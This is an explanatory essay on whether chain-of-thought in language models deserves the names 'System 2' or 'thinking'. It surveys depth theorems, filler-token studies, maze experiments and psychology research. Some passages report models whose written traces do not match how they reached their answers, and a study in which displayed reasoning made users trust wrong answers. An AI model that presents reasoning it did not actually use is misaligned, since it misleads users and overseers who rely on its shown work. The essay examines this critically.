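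In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a "System One" model that answers after a single pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat Jev as a reasoning model with an empty chain of thought. They use only this description, not Kahneman's theory, to conclude that it can do well at tasks like classifying text or routing requests but will fail on long problems in which each step depends on the last, however its developers train it.

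### Tracking a ball under shuffled cups

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text receives information from the previous layer's output at earlier positions. A network with 32 layers can therefore do at most 32 such steps in a row. A longer prompt adds more positions to process in parallel but no more layers.

Writing a token gets around this limit. The token comes from the top layer's output and enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so its value can go through every layer again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A chain of thought supplies serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the last.

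Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under cup 2, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Move | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Cup 2 |
| Swap cups 1 and 2 | Cup 1 |
| Swap cups 4 and 5 | Cup 1 |
| Swap cups 1 and 4 | Cup 4 |
| Swap cups 3 and 4 | Cup 3 |
| Swap cups 3 and 5 | Cup 5 |

The last swap moves the ball only because the fourth swap left it under cup 3. A model that writes down the ball's position after every move can work out each new position from just the previous one and the next move, however long the list is. A model that has to answer at once must work through the whole list within its layers.

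To track the ball, a language model doesn't need a separate layer for each swap. It can combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement without knowing where the ball is, while other parts of the network combine the third and fourth, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. A model with a fixed number of layers can still only track a limited number of swaps, but far more than if each swap needed its own layer.

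Other problems look just as long but need hardly any depth. If someone moves the hand of a clock forward or back a thousand times, by a given number of hours each time, the order of the moves doesn't affect where the hand ends up, so a network can add them all up in parallel. The length of a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a chain of thought.

### What theorists have proved

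Complexity theorists make this distinction precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Four classes of problem matter here, where *n* is the length of the input:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a depth that stays constant as *n* grows. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and each gate may take any number of inputs.
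- TC⁰ is the same except that it also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting easy, so the clock problem belongs here.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*, with at most two inputs per gate. The cup problem is among the hardest in this class.
- P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in an amount of time that grows polynomially with *n*.

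A single forward pass stays within TC⁰ if the precision of the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes as the model writes more tokens before its answer.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
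| About log *n* | At most what a computer can solve with a memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The limits in the table depend only on the assumption about precision. To show what a transformer can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealized kind of attention, the mechanism that gathers information from earlier positions. Each part weighs the tokens it selects equally and ignores the rest. They also assume that a position cannot attend to itself, and they use a slightly generalized form of normalization, which rescales values between layers.

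Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for school mathematics. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, which limits the numbers to finitely many values. If a transformer's depth is fixed and its size grows only polynomially with the problem, some arithmetic expressions are too long for it to evaluate directly, and some systems of linear equations are too large for it to solve directly. But if it writes out its working step by step, five layers are enough to evaluate expressions of any length, and four are enough to solve systems of any size. The extra capacity comes entirely from feeding the written steps back in as input.

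The proof by Li and colleagues shows most directly what the tokens do. They assume constant precision, which is closer to real hardware and restricts a single pass further, to AC⁰. For any circuit with *T* gates, they build a transformer whose chain of thought is *T* tokens long, with each token giving the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model looks up the two earlier values it needs and combines them.

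These theorems are weaker evidence about real chatbots than they may seem. The results showing that a single pass can't solve the cup problem or school arithmetic depend on the conjecture, widely believed by complexity theorists, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them. The negative results guarantee only that each model fails at some prompt length. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated this length for a related theorem by Chen and colleagues, which doesn't need the conjecture, and found that the guarantee for a 28-layer model begins at prompts of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

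### Where the limit appears in practice

Trained models run out of depth much earlier. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the level of guessing. To test whether the chain helps only by giving the model more to learn from, they trained other models with the same intermediate results as targets, but didn't let them write the results down before answering. Only the models that wrote a chain did the task well.

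He and colleagues measured how many moves a network can combine in a single pass. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that make up the group A₅, and the network had to give the combined effect of a whole list. Without a chain, networks with two layers could handle about eight moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Beyond those lengths, their answers fell towards chance. Because the networks handled more moves than they had layers, they must have been combining moves in parallel. Networks with four layers that wrote down the running result got every answer right at all lengths tested, up to 128 moves.

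They also trained models to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on, and none did better than guessing. This result fits less neatly, because a network that can follow 30 moves in one pass should easily combine two. The failure seems to come from training, and it shows that a model may need a more detailed chain than the theory requires.

The theory also implies a limit on what practice can achieve. Distillation can turn a slow skill into a fast one, but a distilled model that answers in one pass still has a fixed depth, like any other. He and colleagues conclude that no training method can fit the reasoning for a problem like the cups into a few tokens once the list is long enough. This conclusion would help an engineer decide what to distill more than the comparison with practice would.

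Results on ordinary benchmarks roughly follow the expected pattern. Kurtulush compared short direct answers with chains of thought in three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy with a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) | +54 to +68 points |
| MMLU and ARC-Challenge (mostly knowledge and science) | 0 to +5 points |
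| HumanEval (programming) | −29, +9 and +23 points |

Accuracy without a chain also fell as individual problems needed more steps, while accuracy with a chain hardly changed. However, GSM8K problems need only two to eight steps, and the models had 28 to 64 layers, so a strict limit on depth can't explain why they failed. They must have learned to use only a small part of their depth. The multiple-choice results may also reflect questions the models had seen in training. Kurtulush attributes the HumanEval differences to model size, but the model that lost 29 points and the one that gained nine were almost the same size.

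### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought does two things at once. It adds serial depth, and it also gives the network more positions at which to compute. Researchers separate the two with filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Because the dots are fixed in advance, no result travels through them from one pass to the next. They make the computation wider without making it deeper. (Sampling many answers and taking a vote also adds computation in parallel.)

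Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that extra parallel computation can be enough, without extra sequential steps. In one of their tasks, the model gets a list of numbers such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and must decide whether any three add up to zero when each digit is added separately and the tens are dropped. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both come to 10. A network can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, all in parallel. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third number cancels that sum, and at the final position it checks whether there was a match at any dot.

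A small four-layer transformer solved this task perfectly with dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions broken into the same independent pieces. Training on more natural solutions, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, didn't teach it to use them. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from such filler on standard benchmarks.

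Some later models gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. With ordinary written reasoning, the same model solved 91%, so filler recovered only about an eighth of what it lost by answering immediately. Many other models, including GPT-4.1, showed no clear gain. On generated arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% when the problem was repeated.

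Where the filler is placed also matters. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% on a task that involved looking up a fact and then finding a letter's position. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on any of the study's tasks. The computational account predicts this. Each position in a transformer can use only the text before it, so dots placed before the question can't be used to process it.

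Filler can affect accuracy in ways other than by adding computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a large Qwen model on multiplication. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its accuracy by 1.5%, while the names of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero. Both kinds of filler give the network more positions, so the words must have changed how the model behaved. A similar effect may explain why the smallest model gained the most, 12 points, in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025), whereas Greenblatt found that weak models gained little or nothing. Jang and colleagues think that the extra positions make up for a small network's limited capacity, but a weak model might also respond differently to the format of the prompt.

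Filler does not work in place of a chain of thought when a task needs serial depth. When He and colleagues made this substitution in their small networks, accuracy on A₅ fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. They repeated the test with open Qwen3 models, which never scored above 3% without their reasoning. This result is less informative because the models did equally badly on tasks that a shallow circuit can solve in principle.

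So "thinking longer" can mean two things in a transformer, and only one of them helps with the cups. It is hard to say which system Claude Opus 4.5 uses when it answers after 300 meaningless numbers, because it does extra computation, as System 2 should, but writes no steps. Describing only how much computation is done, and in what order, avoids this difficulty.

### Long chains that lose track

A model that writes enough steps can in theory follow any number of swaps, but in practice it makes mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that involved putting 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbors. A simple program can solve these by moving each item into place in turn. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

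Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the number of swaps at which accuracy falls below 50%. It was between 19 and 31 for the models they tested. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% with a chain of thought and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that searched for the solution.

Their explanation is that small errors add up, and that each step is a little less reliable than the one before it. For GPT-4o they estimate an error rate of 2% at the start, which rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. The chance of getting through *m* steps without a mistake is then at most

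exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001 × *m*(*m* + 1)/2).

For 22 steps this gives exp(−0.44 − 0.253), or 50%. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, the model would have reached about 35 steps before its chances fell to 50%. The researchers fitted these figures to GPT-4o's results, so the match at 22 steps is not an independent test, but the data favored a rising error rate over a constant one. The researchers suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, making it harder for the model to pick out the current state.

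Encouraging the models to reason longer raised accuracy by about one point. Telling them how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised it by four to seven points. Guo and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 ideal solutions, which raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. They take this as support for a limit built into the architecture.

That conclusion goes too far, because the four-layer networks of He and colleagues were also transformers and followed 128 moves without a mistake. Their task was easier in some ways, since they only had to follow given moves, not find them, and there were only 60 possible states. Even so, the comparison suggests that the limit comes at least partly from how general language models learn to write their steps. The twelve models are also no longer current, and the reasoning models among them ran at medium effort. Newer models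 may well get further before their accuracy falls below one half.

The study shows that serial depth is only part of the computational account. A chain of thought lets a model take more steps, but how many it can use depends on how reliably it carries each result forward. Nobody would have predicted trouble at around 20 swaps from the label "System 2". If anything, they would have predicted the opposite, because slow thinking is supposed to be good at following explicit rules.

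### Two descriptions of one process

Defenders of the analogy can accept all of this and still keep their terms, because a process can have more than one correct description. A program that sorts a list by swapping neighbors is also a pattern of voltages in a chip. The sorting method explains why the program takes so long with long lists, since the same method would be slow on any chip. "System 2" might likewise name a way of working that serial depth makes possible. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes chain of thought as "intended to approximate System-2-like processing", which states its purpose but leaves the mechanism open. Feng and colleagues note that the written solutions in their proofs largely resemble how people write mathematics.

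The reply is a good one, because a purely computational account can fail to explain why a model gives a particular wrong answer. The bat-and-ball problem takes two steps, a subtraction and a halving, and a large model has far more layers than that. Yet the largest versions of GPT-3 usually gave the tempting wrong answer, 10 cents. Too little depth might explain why they were wrong, but it doesn't explain why they answered 10 cents rather than, for example, 7.

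An account without psychology can also include what the model learned from its training text. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the whole process, from tokens to training to generated text, with ideas from information theory, probability and optimization. In such a description, "10 cents" is a probable continuation of the question, but the description would fit equally well if the model had answered "5 cents". Predicting the error in advance requires a way to identify misleading problems. Psychologists identify them as problems where an easy cue points to one answer and a rule to another. Their terms contribute to the explanation unless a statistic about the training text predicts the same errors, in which case the terms are only a convenience.

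Serial depth can't be what psychologists mean by Type 2 thinking, either. Someone who walks home by a familiar route makes each turn from where the last one left her, but she can think about something else all the way, so her route-finding is both serial and automatic. Evans and Stanovich classify serial processing as only a correlate of Type 2 thinking.

The psychological description is useful only if it predicts differences between cases that involve the same amount of computation in the same order. The experiment by Ziabari and colleagues comes close to showing such a difference, because training on intuitive and analytical answers of equal length produced different strengths. But the researchers had written the two styles into the training data themselves, so their result shows that the content of the text matters, which can be true without two systems.

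A harder test would check whether the defining features of Type 2 thinking occur together in a model. Suppose a model needs its chain of thought for some tasks but not others. If the chain works like human working memory, filling the context with unrelated material should disrupt the tasks that need it and leave the others mostly intact. The same chain should also let the model reason from a supposition without later treating it as true. The theorems about depth give no reason to expect these two features to occur together.

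## The view that human terms for model output mislead

On the computational account, a term like "System 2" is at worst unnecessary. Other critics say such terms do harm because people who use them come to believe unverified claims about a model. The complaint long predates language models and was originally about the names programmers gave their own code.

### McDermott's renaming test

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A program runs the same way whatever its parts are called, so a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they were most likely to mislead the researcher himself. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his remedy, which is for the researcher to call the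 loop "G0034" and see if he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* retells another of his examples. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item named HAPPINESS to one named STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second item G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it now seems to contain only the claim that happiness is a G1073.

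Mitchell finds the same habit in later AI. An IBM executive said that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, said that it was only towards the end of a match that the program "thought" it would win. Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When programs outscored people on a test of "reading comprehension", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although a program can do well on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Mitchell accepts that the scientists may mean these words as shorthand, but she thinks the words affect how even experts picture their systems.

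Some of her examples are more misleading than others. AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chance of winning, so "it thought it would win" can refer to a number that its developers can look up. Watson's "reading" refers to no such number. McDermott's test separates the two cases, because the claim about AlphaGo is still informative without the human word. If a developer renames a model's System 2 mode "G0034", the remaining claim is that the mode produces more tokens and gets more answers right on some tasks.

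Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human terms are widespread and increasingly common in research on language models. They think these terms are often useful but worry about the assumptions that come with them, for example, that a model must reason in natural language or that tests designed for people are the right tests for models.

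### The objection to "thinking"

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has made the most sustained case against describing a model's intermediate tokens, the text it writes before its answer, as "reasoning" or "thinking". *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop using this description because it is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and may be leading researchers into fruitless work.

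Kambhampati and colleagues limit their criticism to the raw chain of thought. They exclude the tidied summaries that some companies display, and requests to outside tools, which must be in a form the tools can use. They ask whether the raw text leads to the answer by steps that a reader could follow and check. They leave aside whether it resembles human thought, which they regard as hard to define.

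Critics call human terms for model output wishful because of how developers train reasoning models. A program typically scores only the final answer, so a chain full of mistakes that happens to end correctly earns the same reward as a sound one. This procedure does not push the text towards being valid. The base model has also learned from a great deal of human writing, so it can produce phrases like "wait a minute" whether or not they serve the same purpose as they do for people.

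Their best-known example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" while working on a problem, as if it had suddenly realized something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" signals a change of internal state, while the model has no such state. Its next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token in the input.

This reply is premature because the network computes new internal values on every pass, and these could change sharply at the point where it writes "aha". One extra token can also matter a great deal, as when a model tracking a ball under cups writes down the ball's new position. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether the model's computation changed in an important way, but there is some evidence that backtracking in a chain of thought accompanies real changes in the model's answer.

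The evidence that these terms lead to fruitless research is mixed. DeepSeek took the growing length of R1's chains during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group points out that the training method spreads the reward for a correct answer evenly over all the tokens, and argues that this by itself encourages longer text. Researchers who believe that length measures thought could easily miss that explanation. But the group also criticizes projects that shorten the chains and call the result "efficient reasoning". Shorter chains take less compute to produce whatever they are called, so at least some of this work would be worth doing even without that label.

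Kambhampati and colleagues also say that no theory connects the meaning of the intermediate tokens to the solution, except that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. This claim overlooks the proof by Li and colleagues, in which later steps depend on what earlier tokens record, though it is not yet known whether trained models use their text this way.

### Mazes paired with the wrong working

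The group's main evidence comes from small models and a task in which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data contained no English. In the basic version, each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and a correct path.

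The record came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it might explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where *g*(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell *n*, and *h*(n) is the distance from *n* to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at column 1, row 3, and the goal is at column 2, row 5. The cell to the right of the start is one step away and two from the goal, so its value is 1 + 2 = 3. The cell to the left is also one step away but four from the goal, so its value is 5. A* therefore explores the right-hand cell first. Each time it adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, it writes out the cell's coordinates and both costs. These lines form the trace, which takes the place of a chain of thought.

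At test time, a checking program replayed each trace the model wrote. It rejected the trace if, for example, any line entered a wall or finished with a cell not on the list. It also rejected the trace if the search led to a different path from the one the model gave as its answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues then kept the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths but shuffled the traces among them. Each maze now came with a properly written record of a search through some other maze, with a different start and goal. They also trained a model on mazes and paths without traces. The table gives the percentage of test mazes that the models solved. "Corridor" mazes have no loops, "random-wall" mazes have walls scattered over the grid, and "caves" have open chambers.

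| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Corridor | Random-wall | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridor | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

On corridor mazes, the models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and all of them did far better than the model trained without traces. Of the two models trained on random-wall mazes, the one trained on swapped traces did far better on random-wall mazes and caves. Yet the models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. They typically wrote out a search of a different maze, then gave the correct path through the maze in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the random-wall experiment with different starting weights, and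 again with a different shuffle, the model trained on swapped traces still did better.

Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 corridor mazes, accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces help a model by having a consistent pattern, whether or not they are correct.

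Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's accuracy while making its traces less valid. The researchers rewarded the random-wall model that had learned from correct traces for producing correct paths. Its accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The corridor model's traces did not deteriorate like this.

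Some of the other evidence is weaker. Valmeekam and colleagues say that if validity reliably predicted correct answers, every correct answer would follow a valid trace. That standard is strict, since one bad line in a trace of thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. The corridor model nearly met it on familiar mazes, where 98% of its correct answers followed valid traces. In a separate test with longer searches than any in training, the figure fell to 52%, but the model solved only 16% of those mazes.

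It is also unclear why irrelevant traces help at all. They may act like filler tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that we might think of intermediate tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, some added text *A* makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T).

Training teaches the model to produce a suitable *A* for each task, and the inequality can hold even if *A* makes no sense to a reader. The researchers call this idea speculative. It is compatible with meaningful text, since a correct half-finished calculation also raises the chance of a correct answer.

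The biggest reason for caution is a follow-up experiment in the paper's appendix. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 corridor mazes with traces written in English. With no traces, it solved 99.7% of new corridor mazes, which left almost no room for improvement. On mazes with long winding passages, it solved 78% without traces, 77% with swapped traces and 99% with correct ones. Correct traces beat swapped traces on all five types of maze. Swapped traces beat no traces on only one type, where the model solved 0.7% of mazes with swapped traces and 0.2% without traces.

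The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their main experiment. The results show that a model can solve most corridor mazes after writing nonsense, but they give little support to the idea that nonsensical traces are as useful as sensible ones. This model is much more like the ones people use, and its traces helped mainly when they were about the right maze.

Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning that people can interpret, not that they never can. When a chain of thought does make sense, they say, this may be a coincidence that comes from sensible explanations in the training data. The experiment supports this claim well, since one model that succeeds with meaningless traces is enough to show that traces can help without meaning. We can't infer from it how often the chains of a large reasoning model are meaningless.

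### What people assume about slow thinkers

Suppose a developer finds that a model writes 5,000 tokens before answering and is right more often than when it answers at once. If the developer reports that the model "thinks before it answers", readers will reasonably infer both facts. They are also likely to assume that the model made an effort, took care and checked its answer, because people who think for a long time often do. Each of these may be true, but the developer measured none of them, and each needs its own experiment.

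Checking is the easiest of these to read into the text. Kambhampati and colleagues reproduce part of R1's output on a planning puzzle, in which the model writes that it will check each step's prerequisites and effects. A person who wrote this in an exam would normally go on to do it, but when a model writes it, the sentence is evidence that such sentences are common in its training data. To find out whether the model is checking, a reader would have to see whether it corrects wrong steps.

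In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) report 13 studies, 11 with people and two with ChatGPT, that measured how strongly participants favor those who appear to think slowly. Participants read short descriptions of people solving complex reasoning problems. One person "follows their intuition" and spends little time or effort, while another "reflects deeply" and spends a lot. Each description also calls the person's answers very accurate or very inaccurate, or leaves accuracy out. In most of the studies, participants then rated from 0 to 10 how well each person reasoned, how smart the person was, and how far they would follow that person's advice.

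People rated the slow thinker higher at every level of accuracy. In the first study, the difference was about one and a half standard deviations when the description didn't mention accuracy and at least half a standard deviation when it did. The researchers then tried to remove the preference by giving both people the same score of 95% and, in another study, by saying that the intuitive person did not *need* to spend much time. The preference remained in both cases, and it also appeared among participants in France and India.

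Time pressure didn't remove the preference for slow thinkers either. In the most demanding study, participants had 5.5 seconds to give a rating while remembering a pattern of five crosses in a grid. Without information about accuracy, they still rated the slow thinker 1.9 points higher, compared with 2.8 points when they could take their time. De Neys and Raoelison conclude that the preference for deliberation is itself mostly intuitive. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026) found the preference again in another 241 people.

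In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on someone who would then solve a reasoning problem. About 77% bet on the accurate slow thinker and 22% on the accurate fast one. But the study described both people's accuracy only as "very high", so someone who suspected that the slow thinker was slightly more accurate would have been sensible to bet on them. The study with identical 95% scores is better evidence of a preference that accuracy can't explain.

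ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, each given the descriptions 240 times, rated them nearly the same as people did. Their average ratings were within about 0.6 and 0.4 points of people's, respectively. Both models are old now, and the result reflects their training text, where praise for careful thought is common, more than how they reason. But it shows that a model can express approval of deliberation without deliberating, since the models were only producing ratings.

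These descriptions were all of people, so they can't show directly what happens when a chatbot displays its reasoning. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that the effect of presenting a model's answers as quick or as the result of long reasoning still needed study. In a later study of this kind by Kambhampati's group, participants saw a model's answers to questions they couldn't check, either alone or with the intermediate tokens or a summary of them. Those who saw the reasoning trusted the answers more, whether or not they were correct, and were more likely to accept wrong ones.

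That is the best evidence for the charge of false confidence, but it concerns the effect of showing people the text, not of calling it "thinking". Several paragraphs of plausible working might impress readers just as much without that word. To isolate the word's effect, researchers would need to show people the same text under different labels, such as "thinking" and "intermediate output". If trust hardly changed, the main problem would be how the text is written, and renaming it would do little for users.

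### When avoiding human terms is the mistake

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of mental terms for machines, arguing that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals if this lets us predict its behavior reliably. Someone playing a chess computer does well to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, because nobody could work out its next move from the state of its circuits. In an earlier example, Dennett mentions a programmer who said that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This isn't written anywhere in the program, but the remark helps predict how the program will play.

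Dennett defends mental terms and McDermott complains about their use, but both judge a term by what it does for the person using it, and a term that yields no successful predictions fails by either standard. If a term does help people predict behavior, Dennett thinks it needs no further justification, even if nothing inside the machine corresponds to it piece by piece, whereas McDermott wanted the programmer to show that the program carries out some part of understanding. By Dennett's standard, a defender of "thinking" could therefore accept the maze results and still use the word for models whose behavior it helps predict.

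Other philosophers warn that critics can be so afraid of treating machines as human that they overlook abilities the machines have. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say that researchers are quick to ask whether a model passed a test without having the ability being tested, but seldom ask whether a model that failed has the ability anyway.

One mistake is to conclude that a model lacks the ability being tested when something else caused it to fail. For example, researchers can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgment about grammar. In another case, people had outscored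 models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and practice. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The other form of the bias is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general way of adding numbers that differs from the human one. They argue that it can add, whereas a model that has memorized a huge table of sums cannot. They judge a method by whether it is robust and works on new cases.

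Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats a stretch of its internal computation instead of writing steps. In one test, it had to say what was too big to fit in some jars, glow sticks or the jars themselves. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Someone who thinks reasoning must consist of sentences would have to say that this model does none. Kambhampati and colleagues would also reject that conclusion, since they want developers to be free to use intermediate steps that no person can read.

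Cameron Buckner, also a philosopher, thinks that critics often compare machines with an idealized human. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, he finds this bias in the familiar complaints that neural networks need too much data, break easily, can't be understood and find tricks instead of real solutions. An earlier paper of his, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that psychologists who study animals spent over a century learning not to see human abilities where there were none, and have only recently begun to worry about overlooking abilities that are there. He uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of defining abilities in human terms and then exaggerating how well people perform.

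The maze study is open to this charge in one respect. Its checker rejects a trace for a single wrong line, and people solving a maze on paper would surely write wrong lines too. People also give reasons that played no part in their choice, as Wason's participants did. If a chain of thought must be free of errors and always produce the answer to count as thinking, much human thinking won't count either.

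But the comparison between correct and swapped traces doesn't depend on any human standard, because it compares models with models. The corridor model also does badly on Millière and Rathkopf's own test. Kambhampati's group gave it 100 grids in which the start and goal were in open space, so almost any direct route would work. It solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. Since it fails even on empty grids, its method is not a general way of finding paths, human or otherwise.

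### Rewriting a sentence about a model

Critics and defenders of human terms could both accept the practice of restating a claim in terms of what someone would have to measure. For example, people who compare token counts with human response times are often tempted to say something like "The model thinks harder about harder problems."

For the maze models, "thinks harder" can mean that the model writes more tokens before its answer, and a "harder" maze can be one on which A* needs more operations. The sentence also implies that the extra tokens are useful, so removing them should do more damage on harder mazes. Finally, the mazes should be of a kind that the model did not train on, because on familiar mazes it might only have learned how long the traces usually are. The sentence then becomes:

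*On unfamiliar kinds of maze, the model writes more tokens when A\* needs more operations, and cutting this text short reduces its accuracy most on the mazes that need the most operations.*

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the claim about length on the corridor model. On corridor mazes, the rank correlation between the length of its traces and the number of A* operations was 0.98, so it nearly always wrote more for harder mazes. On random-wall mazes, the correlation was only 0.02. But the model solved none of those mazes, and a person who is completely lost may not spend more time on harder problems either. A fairer test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can sometimes solve, such as corridor mazes for the random-wall model, which solved 41% of them.

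If a model passed both parts of the test, "thinks harder about harder problems" would be a reasonable shorthand for the result. Calling the model careful as well would require a different test, such as whether it corrects a wrong step that an experimenter inserted into its working.

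## What psychologists dispute about the two systems

A developer who says that a model has a System 2 is comparing it with a theory of human thinking that psychologists still dispute. A model could therefore fit Kahneman's description of people exactly and still not behave like people. Some critics accept that there are two kinds of thinking but reject the usual account of what each can do and how people switch between them. Others deny that there are two kinds.

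### Answers that only slow thinking can reach

The psychologist Wim De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, attacks two assumptions behind most dual-process theories. He calls one of them exclusivity. It holds that on certain problems, deliberation can produce an answer that intuition can't. (Psychologists use "deliberation" for slow, effortful thinking in general.)

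Suppose people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, but people often prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the textbook account, people intuitively judge by the number of red marbles and compare proportions only when they deliberate, so those who choose the small tray must have overruled their first impulse.

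The exclusivity assumption concerns only problems like this, where an easy cue and a rule point to different answers. Nobody doubts that adults can see at once that nine is more than one. Psychologists have made the same assumption about moral and social choices. In one influential theory, people intuitively judge it wrong to kill one person to save five, and can approve of it only by deliberating. Theorists of cooperation disagree about whether generosity comes from intuition or deliberation, but both camps attribute generosity to one and selfishness to the other.

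The older evidence for exclusivity is weaker than it looks. People who answer such problems correctly tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, but this doesn't show that they thought of the wrong answer first, since they may have deliberated from the start. Time pressure and extra memory tasks lower accuracy, but only from 62% to 52% in a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that De Neys cites. If the right answers had depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much further.

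### Asking for two answers

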